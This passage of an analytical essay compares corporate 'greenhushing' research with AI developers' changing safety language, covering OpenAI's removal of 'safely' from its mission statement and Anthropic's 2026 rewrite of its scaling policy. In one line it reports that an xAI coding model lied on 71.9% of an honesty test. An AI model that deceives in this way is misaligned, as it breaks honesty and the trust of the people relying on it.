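The second survey did ask for reasons. Grist reports that well over half of the companies that admitted to greenhushing mentioned changing regulations, and some mentioned a lack of data or of guidance on how to word their claims. Fear of scrutiny by investors was a top reason for 57% of oil and gas companies and 51% of environmental services companies. None of these answers isolates fear of being called hypocritical. An executive who worries about "scrutiny" might fear an embarrassing comparison by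 an activist, a fine from a regulator, or criticism from a shareholder who thinks the company spends too much on the climate.

The breakdown by industry offers some support for Carlos and Lewis. Environmental services companies, which include renewable energy and recycling firms, were the most likely to be cutting back their messages, at 88%, compared with 72% for oil and gas. We would expect this difference if greenhushing mostly affects companies with good environmental reputations. But consumer goods companies came second, at 86%, and they aren't especially known for being green.

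South Pole has a commercial interest in companies publicizing their climate action. It develops and finances carbon projects, advises companies on their climate plans, and tells clients to communicate openly about their targets. A company that can't advertise its climate action has less reason to pay for it. South Pole would also lose business if companies stopped using purchased credits to claim they are "carbon neutral", one of the claims regulators and campaigners have attacked most. This gives South Pole a reason to present companies saying less as a loss for the climate, though it doesn't make the survey answers false.

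The NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation, doubts that greenhushing is a trend. It points out that nobody independently checked what the companies told South Pole. It has also analysed more than 70 corporate climate strategies since 2022, and found no sign that companies were backing away from transparent, well-supported communication. Instead, it found companies dropping misleading claims. Danone, for example, stopped describing individual brands such as Evian as carbon neutral, and promised to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030. Volvo Group dropped similar claims about some of its factories and set out specific measures for its supply chain.

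Like the precise developer, Danone and Volvo cut back on one kind of claim but gave outsiders something better to check. South Pole asks whether a company is communicating less, so it could easily count such a change as greenhushing, which makes the institute's criticism serious.

The institute's own method has the opposite weakness. An analyst who reads published strategies can see when a company replaces a bad claim with a good one, but can't see an achievement it never published. The institute also studied some of the world's largest companies, which have trouble hiding anything. Its evidence shows that some apparent silence is an improvement in honesty, but can't show that true greenhushing is rare. Planet Tracker is more suspicious of the companies, and its paper *Greenhushing* warns that the practice could be a more sophisticated form of greenwashing. A company that gets credit for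 being "quietly" green without publishing anything avoids having its record checked.

Newer surveys mostly agree that companies are talking less about sustainability than they are doing, but disagree about how many have gone quiet.

- The ratings company EcoVadis surveyed 400 executives at US companies with revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. Fast Company Middle East reports that 87% had maintained or increased their investment in sustainability, while 31% were communicating less about it. Only 7% were cutting investment, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Companies Are Still Investing in Sustainability*.
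- A Harvard researcher and an independent consultant surveyed 75 firms, also in 2025. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) reports that 85% had kept or expanded their programmes and 16% had publicly reaffirmed them.
- Workiva, which sells reporting software, commissioned a survey of nearly 1,500 professionals for a 2026 report. In ESG Today's *Only 3% of Companies Cut Back on Sustainability Communication and Initiatives*, 43% of companies had become more cautious in public while continuing their work, but 47% had become more open.

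The 75-firm survey's test of public reaffirmation is demanding, because a company can fail it while leaving its old statements online. The Workiva result fits least well with a general silence, since slightly more companies had become more open than had become more cautious. EcoVadis and Workiva both sell services to companies that report on sustainability, so they benefit from the message that the work is continuing.

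These surveys rely on companies to say whether they are keeping up their efforts, and a company that is cutting back has an obvious reason to say it isn't. In GlobeScan and BSR's *State of Sustainable Business* survey, 27% of companies were reducing their investment in sustainability, yet 90% said they were maintaining or increasing its implementation, so at least 17% must have given both answers. Those companies may have found cheaper ways of doing the same work or finished paying for expensive equipment. But some companies that seem only to have gone quiet may well be cutting back.

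### Law, politics and other reasons to say less

In South Pole's second survey, French companies were the most likely to be greenhushing, at 82%, and France has laws that specifically restrict green claims. US companies were the second least likely, after Japanese ones. Grist found this surprising, because conservative politicians there were already attacking companies for their environmental policies. At that point, more companies seemed to be staying quiet because of regulation than because of politics.

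By the end of 2025 the political threat in the US had grown. An employee of a large US company with an electric fleet refused to let Trellis write about it, saying that President Trump hated electric vehicles and "We don't want a target on our backs." Sixteen Republican-led states attacked Google and other technology companies for how they used renewable energy certificates. Bloomberg Green found that S&P 500 companies were using sustainability terms 76% less in their earnings calls than three years before, though the count doesn't show whether a company was talking less about sustainability or using different terms.

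The company with the electric vehicles was greenhushing because it feared political backlash rather than accusations of hypocrisy. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it kept quiet about its safety testing because the government thought such testing slowed progress.

Other companies have withdrawn claims under legal pressure. In November 2025 the meat producers Tyson and JBS settled complaints by agreeing to tone down or drop their claims about reaching "net zero" emissions. Earlier that year a German court ruled that advertisements describing the Apple Watch as "CO2 neutral" were misleading and broke competition law. The meat companies' changes weren't necessarily greenhushing. If a claim is misleading, removing it corrects an exaggeration rather than hiding an achievement.

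When a company drops environmental claims after an incident, it can be hard to tell whether it feared legal action or accusations of hypocrisy, because the same incident may prompt both fears. The wording it removes offers one clue. Lawyers worry most about specific factual claims, since a court can find them false, while critics can accuse a company of hypocrisy even over a vague slogan about caring for the planet. If the company deletes its precise claims and keeps the slogans, legal caution is the more likely reason.

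Some greenhushing has more ordinary causes than fear of being called hypocritical. Jason Jay of MIT Sloan gives two in the World Economic Forum's *What is ‘greenhushing’ and is it really a cause for concern?*. One is that customers may suspect a green product works less well, for example that a "green" bathroom cleaner won't remove mildew. The other is that latecomers get no credit, because the first company to reach net zero makes the news but nobody cares about the 347th. Similarly, an AI developer might avoid the word "safe" because customers take it to mean that the chatbot will refuse their requests, or because every rival already uses it.

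### What this predicts for AI developers

If AI developers behave like the companies on the Dow Jones index, the ones best known for safety should be the most likely to stop mentioning it in their announcements after a safety incident, because each mention would remind people of the incident. A developer with a weak reputation for safety has less to lose, so it might even talk about safety more. It might advertise its tests or hire a respected expert, in the hope of answering its critics.

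The incident would have to involve the developer's own product or conduct, because the companies in the study were responding to attacks on themselves. It would also have to concern safety, because a copyright lawsuit or a dispute over executive pay is bad publicity but doesn't contradict a claim to be careful. If a developer cuts its safety language as much after a copyright case as after a safety incident, fear of hypocrisy probably isn't the reason. The well-regarded developer would also have to keep up its safety work, since otherwise it would be retreating.

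The silence is also likely to be temporary. AMD resumed publicising its award after the two years. A company can easily leave an award out of one annual report and restore it later, and few readers will notice. Deleting a word from a mission statement is more conspicuous and can itself provoke the criticism the developer wanted to avoid. Fear of being called hypocritical is therefore likely to affect press releases and advertisements more than founding documents.

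Some patterns would count against the prediction. If all developers softened their wording at about the same time, regardless of their reputations or any incidents, a change in politics or law would be a better explanation. If the developers with the weakest reputations for safety cut their language the most, that would be the reverse of what Carlos and Lewis found. If developers made cuts when they were short of money, without any incident, they would be behaving more like Kim and Lyon's utilities.

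The prediction would be hard to confirm with statistics because there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Carlos and Lewis could draw on 16 years of disclosures by the members of an index. With so few developers, one executive's taste in slogans could hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. The evidence has to come mainly from individual cases, including the dates of the edits and what the developer was doing about safety at the time.

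There is much less support for the idea that developers with poor reputations might talk more about safety, because Carlos and Lewis's finding is about companies that went quiet. A company with a poor green reputation could at least cite its place on the index, which outsiders had awarded. Safety language is mostly a developer's own description of itself, so people who already distrust the developer have little reason to believe it. A developer with a poor reputation might talk more about safety only when it has an outside evaluation to cite.

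## When saying less is the rational choice

Premise 3 is that saying less leaves a developer better off than the alternatives would. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents an economic model of a company deciding how much to disclose while activists watch for hypocrisy. In the model, pressure from activists makes companies with good reputations go quiet and companies with poor ones say more.

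Lyon and Maxwell started from a puzzle about oil companies. BP often talked about its efforts against global warming, and activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it a mock award for greenwashing. Exxon was one of the loudest sceptics of climate change, yet activists paid it less attention.

### What the company knows and what it can hide

The company in the model has two activities that affect the environment. Each one succeeds with probability r. A success adds u to the company's value and a failure adds a smaller amount, d. Everyone knows r, so it works like a reputation. The results eventually become public, but the manager learns each one early with probability θ. Outsiders know θ but not whether the manager has already learned a particular result.

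For an AI developer, the activities could be two safety tests of a new chatbot, one for advice on self-harm and one for help with weapons. The manager can publish or withhold each result but can't falsify it, because outsiders can check published results. Investors then value the company based on the results it published and what they infer from any that are missing.

The activist investigates only if the company announces a success without reporting on the other activity, so a company that announces nothing faces no investigation. If the company hid a failure it knew about, the activist has a probability α of proving this and running a campaign that imposes a penalty P, which makes the expected penalty αP. The activist doesn't punish the failure itself.

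This penalty changes the manager's decision only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. A manager who knows only of successes will announce them, and one who knows only of failures will keep quiet. A manager who knows of one of each can report both, report only the success (greenwashing), or report nothing.

The table below applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two invented companies in this position. A success is worth 10, a failure is worth nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result. Each figure is the company's value minus any expected penalty.

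| What the manager reports | Good reputation (r = 0.8) | Poor reputation (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success, with no activist | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| Only the success, with an expected penalty of 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Both results | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing, with an expected penalty of 10 | 12.7 | 3.5 |

Without an activist, both companies do best by announcing the success and hiding the failure. The penalty makes that a bad choice for both, so the well-regarded company says nothing and the other reports both results. Investors expect the well-regarded company's activities to go well, and its silence may only mean that the manager hasn't learned the results. They value it at 12.7 if it says nothing, but at 10 if it reports both results, because that would prove one activity had failed. Investors expect little from the other company, so the success is worth announcing even if it has to disclose the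 failure too.

When the expected penalty is at least u − d, the most a company could gain by hiding a failure, no company gains by greenwashing. Companies with r above 1/(2 − θ), which is two thirds in the example, then say nothing, and those below it report both results. With a much smaller penalty, companies with middling reputations still greenwash, because they gain a lot from announcing a success and lose a lot by admitting a failure.

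More pressure therefore always reduces greenwashing, but it can also reduce what the public learns. Once the activist arrives, the well-regarded company announces nothing, not even the one true fact it announced before.

The silence works only while outsiders believe the manager might not know the results. If the manager had a 90% chance of learning each result, the dividing line would rise to 0.91 and the well-regarded company would fall below it. Investors would assume it was hiding something, so silence would be worth only 5.7 and the company would do better to report both results. Lyon and Maxwell point out that a company in their model gains nothing by installing a system to monitor its environmental impact, because outsiders become more suspicious of its silence. They see this as a reason for governments to encourage such systems.

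An AI developer with a good reputation for safety fits the description of the quiet company fairly well. Nobody can test a general-purpose chatbot in every kind of conversation, so a developer that says nothing about a risk may not have measured it. That excuse becomes less plausible as particular tests become routine. A developer might also avoid running a test, or avoid disclosing that it runs one, to keep the excuse.

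Lyon and Maxwell found some support for the prediction about companies with poor reputations. Dennis Patten found that major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon had to describe the spill, but its competitors also said more. The better evidence for the prediction about well-regarded companies is Carlos and Lewis's finding that companies kept quiet about their sustainability award when activists attacked them.

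Lyon and Maxwell's model applies better to test results than to slogans, because outsiders can check a published score but can't verify "we put safety first." The model's penalty also differs from the one in premise 1. In the model, a company faces a penalty for hiding a failure it knew about, while a developer that has advertised its chatbot as safe may face one for an incident it did not foresee.

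### A simple case with numbers

A rougher calculation is enough for a general claim such as "our chatbot is safe". The numbers here are illustrative and could be millions of dollars over a year.

A developer that makes the claim gains B = 10 in extra sales and goodwill. A developer that stays silent loses S = 4, because some people take silence as a bad sign. An incident that contradicts the claim happens with probability p. If it does, a developer that made the claim loses H = 100 more than one that didn't, net of any protection that a good reputation provides.

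A developer that makes the claim has an expected payoff of 10 − 100p, where p is the probability of an incident, and one that stays silent gets −4. Silence is better when pH is greater than B + S, which here means when p is above 0.14. At a 5% risk of an incident, making the claim has an expected payoff of 5, so the developer should make it. At 20%, the expected payoff falls to −10, and the developer should say nothing.

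A developer that has already made the claim can't fully undo it by deleting it. Suppose half of the extra penalty remains because journalists can find the old wording in an archive, and critics who notice the deletion cause damage of D = 6. Deleting the claim is then worth −4 − 6 − 50p and keeping it is worth 10 − 100p, so deleting is better only when p is above 0.40.

A developer with a 30% risk should therefore never have made the claim, but once it has, it should leave the claim up. If nobody would notice the deletion, D no longer applies and the threshold falls to 0.28, so the same developer would delete the claim. Developers would therefore probably withdraw claims quietly, by removing the wording in a redesign or a routine filing. But a developer that had cut its safety work would also want to avoid attention, so a quiet deletion isn't evidence of a fear of hypocrisy.

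These results depend heavily on H, the extra penalty for hypocrisy. If H were 20, a developer that had never spoken would stay silent only if p were above 0.70. If H were 10, silence would never be the better choice, however likely an incident was. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, p may be close to 1, since some user will come to harm and the case may well reach the news. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether H is larger than B + S, and the evidence on H is too mixed to settle that.

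### Whether anyone notices

Past corporate climate targets suggest that companies can often drop a promise unnoticed. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their target and 88 missed it. The other 320 stopped mentioning the target and never disclosed the outcome. The researchers found no media coverage of these dropped targets.

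Some of the 320 had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But among the companies whose disclosed emissions allowed the researchers to calculate the outcome, 63% would have missed the original target. The pandemic doesn't explain much of this, because only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Headlines mentioned the failures of two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose shares then did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected over about two weeks. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate a bad incentive, since the companies that admitted failure may have lost more than those that kept quiet. Across all the failures, Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings.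 But the companies' media sentiment and ratings had improved when they first announced their targets.

This counts against premise 3. If a company benefits from making a claim, faces no penalty for breaking it, and can drop it without anyone noticing, the rational policy is to make the claim and drop it later rather than stay silent. AI developers probably can't count on such indifference. Unlike a missed emissions target, a death linked to a chatbot has an identifiable victim and can lead to a lawsuit and front-page news.

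People also watch AI developers' wording more closely. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. People took longer to notice that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement. The tax form with the new wording came out in November 2025, and Fortune (2026), which credits Ebrahim with noticing the change first, covered it the following February.

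The old wording was also easy to recover. Willison took the mission statements from OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024 and published them as a file whose revision history shows every edit. The guess that half the penalty remains after a deletion may therefore be too low. If 80% remained, deleting the claim in the worked case wouldn't be worthwhile at any level of risk, unless nobody noticed.

### Why good developers might have to speak

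The main objection to premise 3 is that customers should be able to infer a bad score from a developer's silence. Suppose four developers run the same safety test, and their chatbots pass 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of it. Customers can check any score a developer publishes. If they assume that a silent developer is average, at 60%, the two best will publish to show that they are better. The average of the two still silent is now 40%, so the developer with 50% publishes as well. Customers then know that the last silent developer has the lowest score.

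In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of this result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may hide data or describe it vaguely, but can't lie. A rational buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

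In the worked case, a sceptical audience means a larger S, the penalty for silence. If S were 40 instead of 4, a developer that had never spoken would stay silent only when the risk of an incident was above 50%.

Milgrom's result depends on conditions that AI developers' customers rarely meet. Buyers must be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something, and in effect to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Lyon and Maxwell's company can stay quiet because outsiders can't do this. Speaking must also have no downside for the seller, but a developer that speaks risks being penalised for hypocrisy. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the rest, much as a developer might choose which test results to put in a launch announcement.

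The audience must also be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. The informed players tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players' beliefs about how the others would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

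So silence may harm a developer less than the theory implies, particularly with ordinary users, who seldom find out what a quiet company knew. Regulators and professional evaluators deal with developers repeatedly, so they have more chances to learn what silence means. But the players in the experiment hid bad news and still announced good news. The result helps to explain how a developer with poor test results could get away with silence, but explaining why one with good results would keep quiet still requires a penalty for speaking.

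Silence is also easier to notice when competitors are talking. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least eight had not yet kept the promise. An outsider can identify those companies by comparing two lists, but would find it much harder to notice that a developer had stopped using the word "safe" in its advertisements.

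### Vaguer words and narrower promises

Besides making a broad claim or staying silent, a developer could say something vaguer, such as "we care about safety", which keeps some of the goodwill and is harder to contradict. It could also make a narrower promise that outsiders can check, as the precise developer did with its self-harm tests.

The next table extends the worked case, again with illustrative numbers. The vague wording has a benefit of 5 and an extra penalty of 40 after an incident. The narrow promise has a benefit of 8, minus 3 for keeping it, and an extra penalty of 20 after an incident. The penalty is smaller because an incident can happen even when the developer has kept its promise.

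| Option | 5% risk of an incident | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claim | 5 | −10 | −40 |
| Vague wording | 3 | −3 | −15 |
| Narrow promise | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Silence | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The broad claim is best when the risk of an incident is below about 6%, the narrow promise is best from there to about 45%, and silence is best above that. At a 20% risk, even the vague wording is better than silence. Showing that a broad claim is too risky therefore isn't enough to establish premise 3, because a different statement may still be better than silence.

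The narrow promise does well here partly because it is easy to keep. If the burden of keeping it were greater than 7, the vague wording would be the best choice at a 20% risk. Real promises can be much more burdensome than running some tests, because they may require a developer to delay a profitable product. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said its original rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Finding that a model had them could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept going.

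Investors may react worse to a promise when they believe it. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 2,417 announcements and finds that share prices tended to fall, and fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible. The companies with the worst reactions later cut their emissions more, so investors seem to have correctly predicted which ones would spend the money. The researchers think companies set targets anyway partly because the benefits come later, when climate regulation arrives. A developer that expects strict AI laws could make safety promises for the same reason.

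A precise promise also makes a breach easy to prove. Gallagher describes a case in the newsletter of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but anyone could compare the two numbers.

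OpenAI faced a less clear-cut dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its own rules appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Still, OpenAI could argue its case, and vague wording gives a company that option after something goes wrong. Vague wording may also help in court, where judges can dismiss loose praise as puffery.

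Vague wording is less persuasive to sceptical readers. In Milgrom's example, a seller says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and a sceptical buyer may conclude that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. A research group or a large business customer would probably treat "we care about safety" the same way, and give the developer credit only for what it can show.

### Customers, recruits and regulators

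B, S and H vary by audience. Ordinary users seldom read safety claims, so with them a developer may gain little by speaking and lose little by staying silent. A hospital or a bank has more reason to ask for evidence, but the developer can show it test results in private and keep the sale without making a public claim that a journalist could quote after an incident. A company that sells mainly to large businesses could therefore lose little by staying silent in public.

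Safety claims can also help with recruitment. The State of AI, a website, relays an interview with an employee named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. One recruit is weak evidence about the others, but a developer that depends on such people has a reason to keep talking about safety, so long as its claims are true. If they are false, new staff will soon find out and can tell their friends. A developer whose reputation is already secure may still gain little from repeating the claims, which is why Lyon and Maxwell's well-regarded company loses so little by going quiet.

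Some customers may dislike safety language. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's list of risks for investors also includes the Pentagon. If an important government customer thought that a developer who talked about safety would be difficult to work with, B could be negative. At B = −6 in the worked case, the developer would do better to stay silent even with no risk of an incident.

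Some laws prevent developers from staying silent about safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Securities law similarly requires companies to warn investors about risks. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI argues that such candour can now hurt the company, because it gives lawyers, short sellers and hostile politicians an official document to use against it.

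A legal duty to speak can also make a developer more careful about saying anything beyond the minimum. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for Anthropic. But breaching a legal duty could damage its reputation more than breaching a voluntary policy, so it would make sense for Anthropic to keep its more detailed promises out of the legal document.

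## What AI developers have changed in their wording

Premise 4 depends on the claim that AI developers have softened their safety language. The clearest examples are from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI removed the mention of safety from its mission statement and left an old safety pledge out of its newer principles. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

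### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI mentioned safety in its mission statement on all eight of its tax forms for 2016 to 2023. The texts Willison collected show how the wording changed.

| Tax year | Safety wording in the mission | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Drops a line about openly sharing its plans |
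| 2020 | Same | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI's own goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence" |
| 2022–2023 | Same, and the AI it builds "safely benefits humanity" | Minor edits |
| 2024 | None | One short sentence replaces the whole text, including the line about being "unconstrained" by financial return |

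OpenAI strengthened the safety language in its mission statement twice before removing all of it at once. On its 2021 form, it made safe AI its own goal rather than something it would help others build, and on its 2022 form, it added the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every filing before the removal contained "safely". Only the forms for 2022 and 2023 did, although all eight contained the phrase "safe AI technology".

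OpenAI's latest return covers 2024, but its wording dates from late 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on 17 November 2025. OpenAI had split into a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit business the month before, and families had begun suing it over harm to users.

OpenAI had already used the new sentence for years. Willison dates the company's charter, a short statement of its principles, to April 2018. OpenAI gave its mission there in the same words as on the 2024 form, apart from a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It then added that it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. When it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) wrote in *OpenAI LP* that it would pursue the same mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". OpenAI followed the mission with a statement about safety in both documents, but not on the 2024 form.

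OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the edit. Gioino's article quotes the company's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", but that explanation refers to how OpenAI rephrased its mission in 2019. It comes from *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), published almost eleven months before Altman signed the form, so it doesn't explain why the tax form changed in 2025.

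The explanation suggests that the change may have been innocent. If OpenAI had regarded the short sentence as its mission since 2019, the tax form was out of date, and someone may have just corrected it during the restructuring. OpenAI also had a good reason to use one version everywhere, because it was planning to make its mission the legal purpose of the new for-profit company. But someone at OpenAI had edited the old text for the 2021 and 2022 forms, when the short sentence was already in use, and had strengthened the safety language both times, so the old text had not been forgotten.

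OpenAI also kept plenty of safety language on the rest of the form. The description of its work in 2024 still includes building AI that "safely benefits humanity", the phrase OpenAI had just cut from its mission. It also covers a new Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024 to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, and two papers on hiring outsiders and using software to look for weaknesses in models. I count 11 words beginning with "safe" in this description, compared with three in the equivalent part of the 2023 form, which is about half as long.

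The deletion is therefore a withdrawal, but it differs from greenhushing, in which companies understate their efforts, because OpenAI was advertising its safety work in the same document. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the restructuring, also listed "building safe and aligned systems" among the company's aims.

It is unclear whether OpenAI retreated as well. Ebrahim cites a report by the news outlet Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, but we can't tell from the name whether the team did any safety testing. OpenAI did accept several safety conditions as part of the restructuring, but that doesn't show whether it now tests its models less than before.

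### A pledge missing from OpenAI's newer principles

OpenAI's charter expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

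This pledge is closer to a commitment in the strict sense than anything in the mission statement, because it describes a situation and what OpenAI would do in it. It still leaves a lot of room for argument, since OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and planned to settle the details "in case-by-case agreements". But if a careful rival were plainly about to build AGI and OpenAI kept racing, critics could point to the pledge.

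Eight years later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It didn't include the pledge to help a rival. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that while continuing to compete.

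Altman didn't mention the charter or explain whether the new principles replace it, so the old pledge may still stand. If it doesn't, OpenAI has withdrawn it without an announcement, which would fit poorly with the new principles' promise to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Altman gave only a general reason for changing positions, that OpenAI has to update its views as it learns. His example was the company's hesitation to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, which he now calls a "misplaced worry".

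OpenAI doesn't appear ever to have used the pledge, so there is no obvious change in practice to look for, but its wording now puts less emphasis on safety. The charter had a section called "Long-term safety", and the new principles have no equivalent heading. Words beginning with "safe" occur eight times in the charter and three times in the principles, though the principles are more than twice as long.

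That count overstates the change. Altman also wrote that OpenAI has a responsibility to minimise harm, that it should err on the side of caution when uncertain, and that it will relax its constraints as evidence comes in. These statements are about safety, even though he didn't use the word. But they are much vaguer than the pledge, and it is hard to imagine an outsider proving that OpenAI had broken one of them.

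### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change is better documented because the company publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, described itself on the first page as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Under the promise, Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. If those weren't ready, it would use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If that was impossible too, it would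 withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete it. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

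Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the old version with the new one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a dangerous model | Use temporary measures or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Rivals don't adopt similar safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own under the escape clause | Anthropic keeps to its own plan, and stronger safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
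| A foreign state might steal a very advanced model | Anthropic must have security that would protect against this | Anthropic recommends such security for the industry and promises research towards it |
| A model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |

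Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is keeping its promises.

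#### How firm the old promise was

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post, quotes an early description of the policy in which Anthropic said its system of safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause if its models advanced faster than its precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. He added that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

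In its 2025 text, Anthropic explicitly promised that if a model in training proved as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training" until that security was in place. An outsider with access to the training records could have checked whether Anthropic kept this promise. An escape clause made the promise conditional, but to use it, Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards because a competitor had none.

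The policy had also been getting looser for some time. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic could relax its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. It broadened this to the footnote's wording in the second version, in October 2024. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy records several other adjustments:

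- In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, arguing that more time would produce better tests.
- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that reached the current one.
- In May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time that month.

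Each of these changes has a plausible technical justification, and Anthropic announced them all. But they also withdrew parts of the earlier policy, and a reader who looked only at the February 2026 rewrite would think the policy had been stable until then.

#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic announced the rewrite on the day it took effect. In its post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

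First, Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it couldn't do that with an ambiguous result.

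Anthropic also blamed politics, saying the federal government had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety, so the regulation the company had hoped for wasn't coming soon. It added that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more advanced models. RAND, a research institute, had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state-backed hackers was "currently not possible".

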